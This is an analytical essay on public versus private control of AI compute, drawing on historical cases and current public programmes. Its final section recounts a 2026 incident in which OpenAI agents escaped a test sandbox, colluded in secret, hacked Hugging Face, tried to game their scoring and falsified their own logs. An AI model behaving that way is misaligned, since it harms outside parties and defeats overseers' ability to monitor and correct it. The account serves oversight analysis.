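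Kline and Moretti's estimates imply that a 1% increase in manufacturing density raises productivity by about 0.2%. Because this percentage effect was about the same everywhere, losses in the rest of the country cancelled out the gains from clustering in the Tennessee Valley. Suppose 100 factory workers move from a county with 10,000 factory workers to a county with 1,000. The small county's manufacturing workforce grows by 10%, so its 1,000 original workers become 2% more productive, which is like gaining 20 workers. The large county's shrinks by 1%, so its remaining workers become 0.2% less productive, which is like losing 20.

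Kline and Moretti estimate that the dams, roads and canal themselves raised national manufacturing productivity by 0.3%, and that the benefits were worth between $23.8 billion and $36.5 billion, compared with $17.3 billion in federal spending.

These national figures are less secure than the local ones, because there is no comparable United States without the TVA to measure against. They come from an economic model, and Kline and Moretti acknowledge that some of its assumptions about labour markets can't be verified. The costs include only federal money, so they omit any uncompensated losses to families displaced by the dams. It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from electricity. Kline and Moretti cite work by Carl Kitchens that found that TVA electricity contracts had only a limited effect on manufacturing.

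The other regions got no authority of any kind, so the study compares a large public investment with none. A private company with the same subsidy might have done better or worse. The TVA is more useful as a warning about how to count the benefits of public compute. A state that builds a cluster and attracts 100 researchers benefits, but the country gains nothing if they would have done the same work elsewhere.

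### The 1956 telephone decree

In the mid-1950s the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) controlled 98% of US long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of local ones. Its subsidiary Western Electric made more than 90% of telephone equipment, and its research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor. AT&T and its subsidiaries were known as the Bell System.

The government sued in January 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, successfully lobbied to keep the company whole. A January 1956 settlement required the Bell System to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge and stay out of every industry except telecommunications. The settlement placed public constraints on AT&T but left it a privately owned monopoly.

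*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured how much other inventors built on the free patents by counting citations, since a new patent has to cite the earlier ones it builds on. The paper matched 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 others from the same year and technology class that had received the same number of citations before the lawsuit. The two groups received similar numbers of citations until 1954. From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited the Bell patents 17% more than they would have without the decree. Young and small firms and individual inventors increased their citations by 32%, and everyone else by about 6%.

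General Electric, Westinghouse and the Radio Corporation of America already had licensing agreements with Bell, so they gained nothing from the decree, and they cited Bell's patents no more after it than before. This suggests that other inventors cited the patents more because of the decree, not because of something else, such as a technical breakthrough in the same fields. Bell built on its own patents slightly less, but this loss was much smaller than the gain among other inventors.

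Almost all of the increase occurred outside telecommunications. A rival could now copy Bell's telephone equipment, but Bell's operating companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. One witness told Congress that permission to manufacture was "rather a useless thing" without a market to sell in. Forcing an AI developer to share its methods might similarly help people who want to use them in medicine or engineering more than companies hoping to compete with the developer, which would still need chips.

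Watzinger and colleagues put the value of the additional patents at up to $5.7 billion. That is an upper limit, because it assumes that nobody would have made any of those inventions without the decree. Citations also leave out unpatented inventions.

The decree did little about the problem that had prompted the lawsuit. A House subcommittee called the decree "devoid of merit" in 1959, but the government did not sue again until 1974. The Defense Department objected again. The breakup of the Bell System took effect in January 1984, 35 years after the first lawsuit. Telecommunications patenting then increased, mostly among companies unconnected with Bell.

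Elected officials had the power to overrule AT&T throughout those 35 years. Much of the delay occurred because one part of the government defended the company against another. The chance of refusal in the formula for time to correction therefore has to include refusal by overseers as well as by executives. A government that depends on an AI company for national defence may be equally reluctant to discipline it.

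### From ARPANET to the commercial internet

The internet began as a way to share scarce computers. In 1969 the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the Defense Department, connected the first machines of ARPANET, a network meant to let researchers at one university use a computer at another. A small office at ARPA chose the contractors and the sites. The engineers published their working documents and invited others to improve them. In the early 1970s the agency offered to hand the network over to AT&T, which declined.

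ARPA-funded researchers then designed TCP/IP, a set of rules that lets separately owned networks exchange data. ARPANET adopted it on 1 January 1983. Anyone could use the rules without buying a licence, so new networks could join without using a particular company's equipment.

In the mid-1980s the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds American research, built a larger network, NSFNET, to connect universities to five new supercomputer centres. Merit, a consortium of universities in Michigan, ran the network's main lines from 1988 with IBM and MCI. The foundation allowed these lines to carry only traffic that supported research and education, so companies that wanted to carry business traffic built their own networks and linked them together. Congress relaxed the restriction in 1992. In April 1995 the foundation shut down NSFNET's main lines because commercial carriers could by then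 replace them.

The handover drew criticism. In 1990 Merit, IBM and MCI set up a non-profit company to run the lines, and a subsidiary of that company began selling commercial access to them. Rival carriers complained that public money gave the subsidiary an unfair advantage, and the foundation's inspector general later criticised the agency for not documenting why it had allowed this. A public compute programme that relies on a private operator could easily have the same problem, because the operator learns the system and gets to know the customers at public expense.

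The internet and France's Minitel both began with public money, but the internet outgrew Minitel. The internet's rules let outsiders attach new networks and services without asking permission, and this seems to explain its growth better than who owned the cables. France's state telephone operator launched Minitel in the early 1980s and put terminals in millions of homes. It was a great success in France, but it depended on one operator's network and billing system, and it closed in 2012. A purely private network might still have been much more closed than the internet, since private online services of the 1980s, such as CompuServe, mainly connected their own subscribers to their own content.

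ARPANET is also mixed evidence for accountable control. Congress funded it, but a few specialists made the technical decisions with little outside interference, and many of those decisions were excellent. Defenders of small expert groups could cite it as one of their best examples. Accountability mattered more later, when legislators could change rules on commercial traffic that no longer suited users and companies.

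### Intelsat

Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, is the most developed example of several governments jointly owning an expensive new technology with commercial uses. It started in August 1964 under an interim agreement. Each country named a government body or a company to invest on its behalf, and votes were allocated according to investment. The American member was Comsat, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose. Comsat began with 61% of the votes, enough to block any proposal, and also managed the satellites. On important matters it needed the support of other members with at least another 12.5%.

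Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, went up in April 1965 and could carry 240 telephone calls or one television channel. By July 1969 Intelsat had satellites over the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian oceans, in time to broadcast the Moon landing around the world. Intelsat's annual charge for a telephone circuit fell from $32,000 in 1965 to less than $5,000 in the early 1980s. Satellites were improving quickly, so prices would probably have fallen a long way under other owners too.

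A permanent agreement took effect in 1973, about three years later than planned. Each member's share now depended on how much it used the system, and no member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board. Every country had one vote in an assembly that discussed general policy. By the late 1990s the American share was only about a fifth. The Soviet Union had stayed out and started a rival organisation, Intersputnik.

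Intelsat was immune from taxes and lawsuits, and its members had agreed to consult it before setting up competing systems that might harm it economically. In 1988 a private competitor, PanAmSat, launched its first satellite, and the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened. Competitors objected to Intelsat's immunities, while Intelsat, with well over a hundred member countries, struggled to make commercial decisions quickly. Its members decided in 1999 to privatise it. In 2000 the US Congress passed a law that would restrict its access to the American market if it delayed, and it became a private company in July 2001. A small intergovernmental body remained to protect services to poorer countries.

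#### A model for an international AI project

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a useful addition to the usual models, the Manhattan Project and CERN, because people would probably use AGI mainly for commerce rather than for war or science. The paper treats Intelsat as "proof of concept" that several countries can build a strategically important technology together, and that both the United States and its allies can gain more this way than if the United States acts alone.

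A related proposal, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, borrows heavily from Intelsat. It describes a project with a monopoly on developing AGI and safeguards to stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. Forethought also favours fixed voting weights, with more votes for larger countries. If each country had one vote, around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. A country might also gain power by rapidly creating digital citizens if votes followed population. However, fixed weights could become badly out of date.

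After 1973, a country's voting share in Intelsat grew as it sent more calls by satellite. That was reasonable when only a telephone service was at stake. In an AI project, the same rule would give more votes to whoever was already running the most AI, so Forethought has good reason to depart from it.

The most encouraging part of the history is that the United States accepted a new agreement that reduced its power, but it needed its partners. A telephone call across the Atlantic by satellite requires a ground station on the other side, so any government could make the system less useful by refusing to take part. A country that led in AI would depend less on its partners, except for those that controlled essential supplies, such as ASML's lithography machines or TSMC's factories. A powerful enough AI system might also help its owner ignore a treaty, which a communications satellite can't do.

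Intelsat was accountable mainly to its member governments and telephone companies. Probably few voters tried to change its prices, because they would have had to persuade a national government to persuade a telephone company to vote differently on a board with many other members.

### Celera and the public genome

The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 and was due to finish by 2005. In May 1998, Craig Venter and others launched a company, Celera, to sequence the entire human genome within three years. The public project soon moved its deadline forward to 2003 and promised an earlier rough draft. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped, while the public laboratories continued until April 2003.

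The public project and Celera released their results on different terms. Under the "Bermuda rules", which the heads of the largest public laboratories had agreed in 1996, those laboratories posted new sequences online within 24 hours. Celera let anyone view its data and let academics use it for non-commercial research. It charged drug companies between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, and anyone who wanted to use the data commercially had to negotiate a licence. These restrictions stopped mattering for each gene once the public project had sequenced it too, and it was widely known that this would happen for all genes by 2003.

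The economist Heidi Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, used this arrangement to test whether the restrictions slowed later research. Out of 27,882 known genes, 1,682 were available only from Celera for some time after 2001. Williams compared them with other genes first sequenced that year:

| By 2009 | Celera's genes | Other genes |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of publications | 1.2 | 2.1 |
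| Share used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

If Celera's genes had been studied and used in tests at the same rate as other genes, scientists would have published about 1,400 more papers on them and companies would have offered about 40 more tests.

But Celera's genes may have been less interesting. Some public laboratories had started with genes they knew to be medically important, such as the one for Huntington's disease, so the remaining genes would look worse for reasons unrelated to licences. Williams therefore also followed each gene over time and found that publications on it increased in the first year after Celera's restrictions ended and stayed higher.

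Another test used only Celera's genes. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the remaining 635 in 2003, and the amount of earlier research on a gene did not predict which group it fell into. Which genes had an extra year of restrictions was therefore close to random. Scientists soon published at similar rates on both groups, but knowledge of what the later group's genes did remained about a year behind. Williams concludes that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%.

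In theory, a company with a promising idea for a test could have bought a licence from Celera, and both sides would have profited. But Celera could not know how much the test would cost to develop. It also seems to have negotiated most of its licences after the other company had spent its money, which left that company with less bargaining power. Some companies presumably expected this and never started work on a test.

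The world may still have been better off with Celera. The company's arrival probably sped up the public project, which would have brought forward research on nearly every gene, while Celera's restrictions affected only 6% of genes for about two years. Williams does not estimate that benefit, but the study suggests that a public body could keep most of it by paying a company like Celera a lump sum and releasing its data immediately.

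The genome case supports both open results and competition. The public project needed a rival to speed it up, and the rival's work became more useful once it was free. A public compute programme could copy the Bermuda rules by requiring anyone who receives computing time to publish their data promptly, though it would need exceptions for dangerous results.

### What varied in each case

Debates about AI often cite these cases as evidence for or against public control, but most of them tested something else.

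| Case | What mainly varied | Why it is hard to apply to accountable control |
|---|---|---|
| Public and private utilities | Ownership | Public officials influenced prices at both |
| Tennessee Valley Authority | Amount of public investment | Other regions had no equivalent programme, public or private |
| 1956 decree | Openness | Bell stayed private and kept its monopoly |
| ARPANET and NSFNET | Ownership and competition | The open technical rules survived the handover |
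| Intelsat | Ownership and competition | Voters had little influence before or after privatisation |
| Celera and the Human Genome Project | Openness | Scientists, not voters, chose the Bermuda rules |
| Elected and appointed utility regulators | Accountability to voters | States that elect regulators may differ in other ways |

The evidence is strongest on openness, because Bell's patents and Celera's gene sequences became free to use at known dates, and researchers could compare them with similar patents and sequences that did not. A government can require openness without owning anything, as the United States did with the 1956 decree.

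Only the last row comes close to isolating the effect of accountability to voters. In some American states, voters elect the commissioners who regulate private utilities, while in others the governor appoints them. In the 2002 study, Kwoka found that elected commissioners, smaller commissions and open meetings of utilities' governing bodies were each associated with lower electricity prices. All three give customers more direct influence. But industrial customers seemed to have more influence over elected commissions, which fits Olson's argument that small groups with a lot at stake organise best.

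Low prices can be a bad result if an elected official holds them down to please voters and leaves a utility without enough money for repairs. Boylan (2018), in *Does Private Ownership Reduce Political Distortions?*, looked for signs of this manipulation in data from 1964 to 1979 and from 1990 to 2014. Private utilities' prices dipped more before elections for governor than city-owned utilities' prices did before elections for governor or mayor. The effect was small, but it was more likely in the most corrupt states. Private utilities did, however, adjust their prices faster when their costs changed.

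Politics distorted private prices more than public ones, according to Boylan, because private ownership moved political control from the city to the state, where it worked less well. Regulating a private utility takes hearings, expert staff and frequent court cases, which most cities can't afford, so the states do it. City voters usually know more about their officials than state voters do, and they are more likely to want the same things. An official who answers to a large, divided and poorly informed electorate has more to gain from a temporary price cut.

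A regulator of AI compute would probably have to be national or international, because no city could supervise a frontier laboratory. It would answer to an even larger and less informed electorate than a state utility commission does.

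## What public compute programmes have delivered

Public bodies already run some AI compute of their own, and their programmes are more relevant to the question than the examples of telephones or satellites. Four of these programmes show how much governments' approaches differ.

| Programme | Who decides on access | Who can overrule them | Size | Main result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
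| National AI Research Resource (United States) | The National Science Foundation and its partners | The president and Congress | About 5,000 H100-equivalents in the pilot | Access for about 900 research teams and educators |
| CalCompute (California) | Nobody yet | The state legislature | No chips | A plan due on 1 January 2027 |
| EuroHPC (Europe) | Expert reviewers, with a separate group for industrial users | A board of governments; the EU's institutions | 19 AI Factories, the largest planned at about 25,000 chips each | New supercomputers and faster access for start-ups |
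| Alps (Switzerland) | The national supercomputing centre and its university partners | The board of the federal universities; the government and parliament | More than 10,000 chips | Apertus, a set of open language models |

### The United States: a national resource built on gifts

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers, teachers and students computing time, datasets and models. A task force ordered by Congress spent a year and a half designing it, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024. The task force estimated that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years.

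The pilot has relied heavily on donations. NSF lists 13 other federal agencies and 28 outside partners. Nvidia pledged $30 million in support, including $24 million of computing time, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and the effects of AI on society. Such gifts let outsiders examine a company's models. But the company can stop giving, so a researcher who hopes for more credits has a reason to soften criticism of it.

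*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NSF has awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to set up and run an operations centre. That is $7 million a year, which can pay for a web portal, user support and coordination among the donors, but not for many chips.

Elected politicians can overrule NSF, since Congress sets its budget and the president appoints its director. The centre's deputy director, Ashley Atkins, said its work is aligned with the Genesis Mission, a White House programme to speed up science with AI. Users have less influence. The centre will set up a user forum and collect feedback, which is consultation rather than accountability in Bovens's terms.

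In its first two and a half years, the pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states with AI resources. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for public compute in California, puts the pilot's capacity at about 5,000 H100s and calls this too little for the country's researchers. If every chip had run continuously and the 900 recipients had shared the time equally, each would have received about 120,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). That is enough to train a small model or study a larger one, but not to build a model close to the frontier.

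The figure of 900 measures access, but it doesn't show how many applicants NSF turned away, what the successful ones discovered, or whether they would have done the same work on rented chips. That last question matters most, as it did for jobs in the Tennessee Valley. If NSF had more good applicants than chips, it could answer the question by allocating the chips by lottery and then comparing the work of those who received them with the work of those who didn't.

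### California: a law without a budget

CalCompute is a planned public cloud for AI research and other projects that benefit the public. California's Senate Bill 53, the 2025 law on frontier models, called for a 14-member consortium to design it. The Speaker of the Assembly, a Senate committee and the agency that runs the state's internal operations would choose the members, who would include academics and worker representatives. The consortium would report to the legislature by 1 January 2027 on how CalCompute should work and what it would cost.

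The bill made all this conditional on funding, which the legislature didn't provide. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026) reports that the state left CalCompute out of its budget in May 2026, eight months after the governor signed the law. An independent group that had been working with the operations agency then formed a consortium itself, with the agency's approval. Its members include researchers from seven California universities and from Empire AI, a similar project in New York. A non-profit that took the name CalCompute has asked for donations to pay for the report.

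The group's director, Daniel Romo, wants to "reintroduce some democracy into this technology". But the group's members chose themselves, whereas legislative leaders would have appointed several members of the official consortium. Their report may well be good, and the legislature can ignore it if it isn't. If the state later builds CalCompute to the group's design, though, people no voter or legislator picked will have written the rules on who gets computing time.

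California has meanwhile kept buying from private companies. In June 2026 the governor, Gavin Newsom, announced half-price access to Anthropic's Claude for state agencies. KQED's *Why California’s Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a similar mix of commercial and public systems in education. The University of California announced another deal with OpenAI in November, while the state's community colleges asked for $21 million to develop a more independent AI network, which they expect to cost a fraction of the price of commercial products. Even a modest public system could help public buyers bargain with suppliers, as the threat of building municipal power stations once held down electricity prices. The threat to switch to a public system is believable for everyday chatbots, which can run on small open models, but not for the most capable ones.

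#### A use for a small cluster

The operations agency published a report on AI safety on 16 November 2026. It recommends that the state own and run CalCompute, and that independent researchers use it to test advanced models and look for security risks. A surcharge on the fees that developers pay to independent verification organisations would fund it.

A surcharge would protect CalCompute from the yearly budget process, where it failed in 2026. It would also be safer than donations, because a developer that disliked a test result could not withhold its payment. But lawmakers review spending less often when they don't have to vote for it, so problems with the programme would be harder to correct.

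The same report's recommendations would give California much more direct power over private compute. According to the summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap the use of AI to design its successors. Four outside experts advised on the recommendations. If they became law, California would gain more control over frontier AI from the shutdown power than from any cluster it could afford to build.

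### Europe: many governments and slow money

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) buys and runs supercomputers for the European Union and its partners. According to its slides *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026), its governing board consists of the European Commission, 37 countries and three private members, which are associations of companies and research organisations.

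Expert reviewers decide most applications for time on the machines, and the wait depends on the request. A developer who wants to test code hears back within two weeks of a monthly deadline. A scientific project that needs an extremely large allocation goes through six months of review, with only two deadlines a year, so a team that just misses one could wait a year for an answer. EuroHPC has created faster routes for AI, with a one-month review for scientific projects and a separate selection group for companies, including start-ups. Officials were able to shorten the wait without a public vote, but they also decided who would benefit.

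Since 2024 EuroHPC has selected 19 "AI Factories" and 13 smaller "antennas". The factories combine a supercomputer suited to AI with data, training and technical help, and the antennas extend access to other places. The largest factories should each have about 25,000 advanced chips, and EuroHPC expects the programme to increase Europe's AI computing capacity fivefold. The sites were due to start work gradually during 2026, so the published achievements so far are mostly equipment and funding, and it is too early to count what users have produced.

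#### What the auditors found

EuroHPC has received the most thorough outside scrutiny of the four programmes. The European Court of Auditors' *Annual report on EU joint undertakings for the 2024 financial year* (2025) found EuroHPC's accounts reliable and its payments legal, but also listed several problems.

- EuroHPC needed 54 staff to manage about €7 billion. The Commission had approved 39 extra posts, to be filled by the end of 2023, and 14 were still empty a year after that.
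- It committed only 22% of its 2024 budget for investments under the Digital Europe programme, and paid out 19%. It had moved resources to the new AI Factories, and cancelled or postponed other projects to do so.
- Private members had contributed €2.8 million towards a target of €900 million for 2021–27. The rules let them contribute only through one small category of grants, so they could hardly have met the target if they had tried.
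- One supplier was in financial difficulty, which put up to €88.4 million at risk.

These findings offer rare evidence of how long a public compute programme takes to correct problems. The auditors had already reported the flaw in the private contributions and the missed recruitment targets for 2021, and both problems remained at least three years later, at the end of 2024. EuroHPC did fix three of the eight earlier problems on the auditors' list, including an incomplete disaster recovery plan. It could fix those by itself, whereas changing the rules on contributions would require a decision by EU governments.

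The European Parliament questions EuroHPC's director in a hearing and then decides whether to approve how EuroHPC spent its budget. This process fits Bovens's definition of accountability well, but it takes time. The vote on the 2024 accounts was due by the end of March 2026, so an error from January 2024 could be more than two years old by the time Parliament voted.

The auditors have also criticised Europe's wider AI policy. A 2024 audit found that the EU had little success in developing an AI ecosystem and had not increased investment as fast as the world leaders, according to Computer & Automation's *EU must 'step up its game' when it comes to AI*. An editorial in the auditors' journal, the ECA Journal (2026), said the findings still appeared "highly relevant". This is an editor's opinion, not a second audit, but it comes from people with access to the evidence.

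#### The gigafactories

On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. Alina Maria Stan reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (2026) that the EU and its member states would provide about €10 billion of the €30 billion cost and private investors the rest. An earlier call drew 76 responses covering 60 sites in 16 countries, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules* (2026).

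Despite the public money, private consortia would finance, build and run the sites. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an opinion piece from a group that works on public digital infrastructure, sets out the terms. The EU promises to buy computing time worth up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and the participating countries must at least match that amount. Public bodies would decide how to use the time they bought, perhaps a third of the total, and the operator would sell the rest.

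Large American cloud companies could be among the first big customers, and the services they run at the sites "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty". Open Future fairly objects that the sites may need the companies Europe wants to depend on less in order to be profitable. But the arrangement shifts some of the risk of a failed project from taxpayers to investors, because governments pay for computing time only once a site can supply it.

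The public share is also uncertain. The EU has committed €1 billion for the first phase, but a further €4 billion depends on a post-2027 budget that governments have not yet adopted. Private investors have to decide whether to build before they know whether their largest public customer will have funding.

The timetable is slow for this industry. Andrei Stan (2026) reports in *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație* that the Commission launched the plan in April 2025, had intended to open bidding in spring 2026, and wants the sites to operate by mid-2028. If global sales of compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would be almost 19 times as high when the sites opened as when the Commission launched the plan. The AI Factories show that European institutions can decide faster. EU governments changed EuroHPC's rules in June 2024, bidding opened in September, and EuroHPC chose the first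 seven sites in December.

### Switzerland: a public machine and an open model

The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, part of the university ETH Zurich, runs Alps, a supercomputer in Lugano. Alps has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, each combining an ordinary processor with an H100-class graphics processor. In September 2025 the centre, ETH Zurich and its sister university EPFL released Apertus, a pair of language models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

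Apertus is more open than most models that companies call open. The developers published the weights, the training code, versions saved during training and the means to reconstruct the training data. They excluded material from websites that had opted out of AI crawling, even if it was collected before the opt-out. They also changed the training method to make the models less likely to repeat long passages word for word. About 40% of the training text was in languages other than English, including Swiss German and Romansh, which a company would have little commercial reason to favour.

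The engineering also succeeded. Researchers had used Alps and its predecessors largely for scientific simulations, but training a large model requires thousands of chips to work on one job for weeks. The team used up to 4,096 chips at once, with each chip about 80% as efficient as in a smaller group. Training the 70-billion-parameter model took over 6 million GPU-hours, or about two months on 4,096 chips.

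In the developers' own tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the larger Apertus model averaged 67%, the same as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and slightly below Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, which averaged 70%. Both of those models were about a year old when Apertus was released. Apertus did worse in mathematics and programming, where companies had made rapid progress by training models on problems with checkable answers. The scores predate a July 2026 update, but the original model was already well behind the best models available at its release, and commercial developers have released several generations since.

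Its size explains much of the gap. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). With 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that comes to about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, below the Sanders bill's threshold of 10²⁵.

Swiss voters had no direct part in any of this. Scientists chose the languages, the data and the release date. The government appoints the board that oversees the federal universities, and parliament approves the universities' funding for four years at a time. A four-year budget gives a project more security than CalCompute had and legislators fewer chances to intervene.

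### How small these programmes are

The five American developers that build most frontier models rent or own far more compute than any public programme has. OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the chips are treated as equal, that fleet could supply all the GPU-hours for the largest training run of Apertus, the main achievement of a national programme, in about three and a half hours. OpenAI could not train the model that fast, because training steps must run in sequence and the chips must exchange data after each one.

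The next table compares the capacity of public programmes with OpenAI's at the same date. The higher figures apply if the chips are newer ones with 2.3 times the computing power of an H100, like Google's TPUv7.

| Public capacity | Chips | Share of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot | 5,000 | 0.3% |
| Alps | Over 10,000 | 0.6% |
| One of the largest AI Factories | 25,000 | 1.4% to 3.3% |
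| One gigafactory | 100,000 | 6% to 13% |
| Seven gigafactories | 700,000 | 40% to 93% |

Even the last row overstates public capacity relative to the company's, because it compares sites planned for 2028 with the company's capacity in 2025, and the public would control only part of those sites. The €30 billion cost is about $34 billion at the exchange rate in ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026), slightly less than the estimated cost of Amazon's New Carlisle campus alone.

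### What the record tests

These programmes show that public institutions can share out scarce computing time legally and widely, and that a public team can train a respectable model and publish almost everything about it. They provide little evidence on whether the public would control frontier compute well, because scientists and officials made nearly all the decisions. At this scale, none of them had to decide whether to halt a dangerous training run, withdraw a model that millions of people relied on, or slow down while a rival continued.

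Someone who favours concentrated control could argue, with some justification, that the programmes are small because they are public. CalCompute was established by law but received no money, while companies were spending tens of billions of dollars on single sites. Chips lose much of their value within a few years, so a frontier programme that missed one budget would soon fall behind. Guaranteeing funding for longer would weaken the legislature's power to withhold it, which is one of the main ways it holds a programme to account. Central banks face the same trade-off, but they don't need to buy a new generation of equipment every year or two.

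Slow procurement is weaker evidence against accountability itself. EuroHPC's projects depend on dozens of governments, private partners and a seven-year EU budget, so some of the delay probably comes from the number of parties involved. A single national agency could answer to its parliament and still buy chips faster, but on government salaries it would struggle to hire people whom AI companies also want.

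Scale matters less for independent testing, and a cluster the size of the NAIRR pilot could support a good deal of safety research. But testers would lack the weights of closed models, which developers keep on their own machines. Outsiders who test through a company's ordinary service depend on its permission and see only the version it chooses to offer. California's proposal could work because it combines public chips with a legal duty on developers to undergo independent testing. Without that duty, researchers using a public cluster would mostly examine published models like Apertus, which anyone can already inspect.

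## How errors in privately controlled compute have been found and corrected

Private developers have already faced decisions that no public compute programme has. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers. By the end of September, OpenAI had twice paused training of its most advanced models. OpenAI, outside investigators and state officials have since published enough dates to show who noticed the error, who could correct it and how long each step took.

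### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was measuring how good its models were at hacking. To get a true reading, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It ran the agents in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. They got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where researchers and companies share AI models and datasets. Most of these dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident:

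| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training runs left one another messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team saw some of this |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about agents in a hacking test | Staff on call advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken over an internal service | OpenAI shut the service down, and restarted its hacking tests two days later |
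| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and ended it |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced the breach |
| 19–20 July | Agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI connected the activity with the breach, told Hugging Face and began containment |
| 21 July | | OpenAI told the public |

OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened. It began containment a day after detecting the activity of 19 July, and told the public a day after that. But containment began nine days after the break-in started, 23 days after the June alert and about eight weeks after an internal team first saw agents misbehaving. The company admitted that it could have responded earlier to some of the signals. In early July, the leaders of incident response did not know about the agents' message board, although colleagues had seen agents using it in May.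 Babcock & Wilcox lost an engineer's warning in a similar way before the Three Mile Island accident.

Most of this delay counts as detection time in the time-to-correction formula, since nobody seems to have refused to fix an error they understood. The threat of removal would therefore have helped little. A duty to report the May incidents to an outside inspector might have helped more, because the inspector could have asked what OpenAI had done about them.

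Hugging Face had skilled security staff, but a hospital or a small business might not have noticed such an intrusion. The earliest clue would then have come from OpenAI's own network, which the agents had also penetrated. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 secrets stored on that network, including credentials from the tool OpenAI used to watch for intruders.

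### An investigation by invitation

OpenAI invited METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it.

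The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and succeeded on a small scale in parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. So even a company that wants to be honest about such an incident can't fully rely on its own logs.

METR took no payment, and OpenAI gave the investigators more material when they pointed out gaps. The first visit lasted two days, and OpenAI invited them back twice. But OpenAI chose the period they could examine. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, the break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. The investigation was about what the agents did, so it did not explain why staff let the test continue after the June alert.

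OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also admitted worrying that companies might stop inviting outsiders if the report made them regret doing so. This worry affected some drafting decisions, although METR stands by its findings. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not have to consider whether it would be invited back.

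### Two pauses

OpenAI stopped some research immediately after the incident and checked each type of work before letting it resume. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a larger step. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It cited both the break-in and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking.

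During the pause, OpenAI extended its monitoring. It now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they must pause the work. If this works, a warning like the one in June should lead to a halt within about an hour. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the work it covers, which is a large increase for a company to accept voluntarily.

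The second pause followed a separate incident on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI's monitors caught it, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had failed. By 18 November, about two months after the incident, OpenAI said it could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and that output would also stop if the control system went down, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. It had also stopped giving models live internet access during training, and required one safety review before employees could use a research model and another before public release.

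The public heard about OpenAI's September training pause several days after it started. OpenAI later said the pause began on the 20th. On Friday 25 September, the company disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching federal government websites. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story carried by KQED, described the decision to pause as coming hours after that disclosure.

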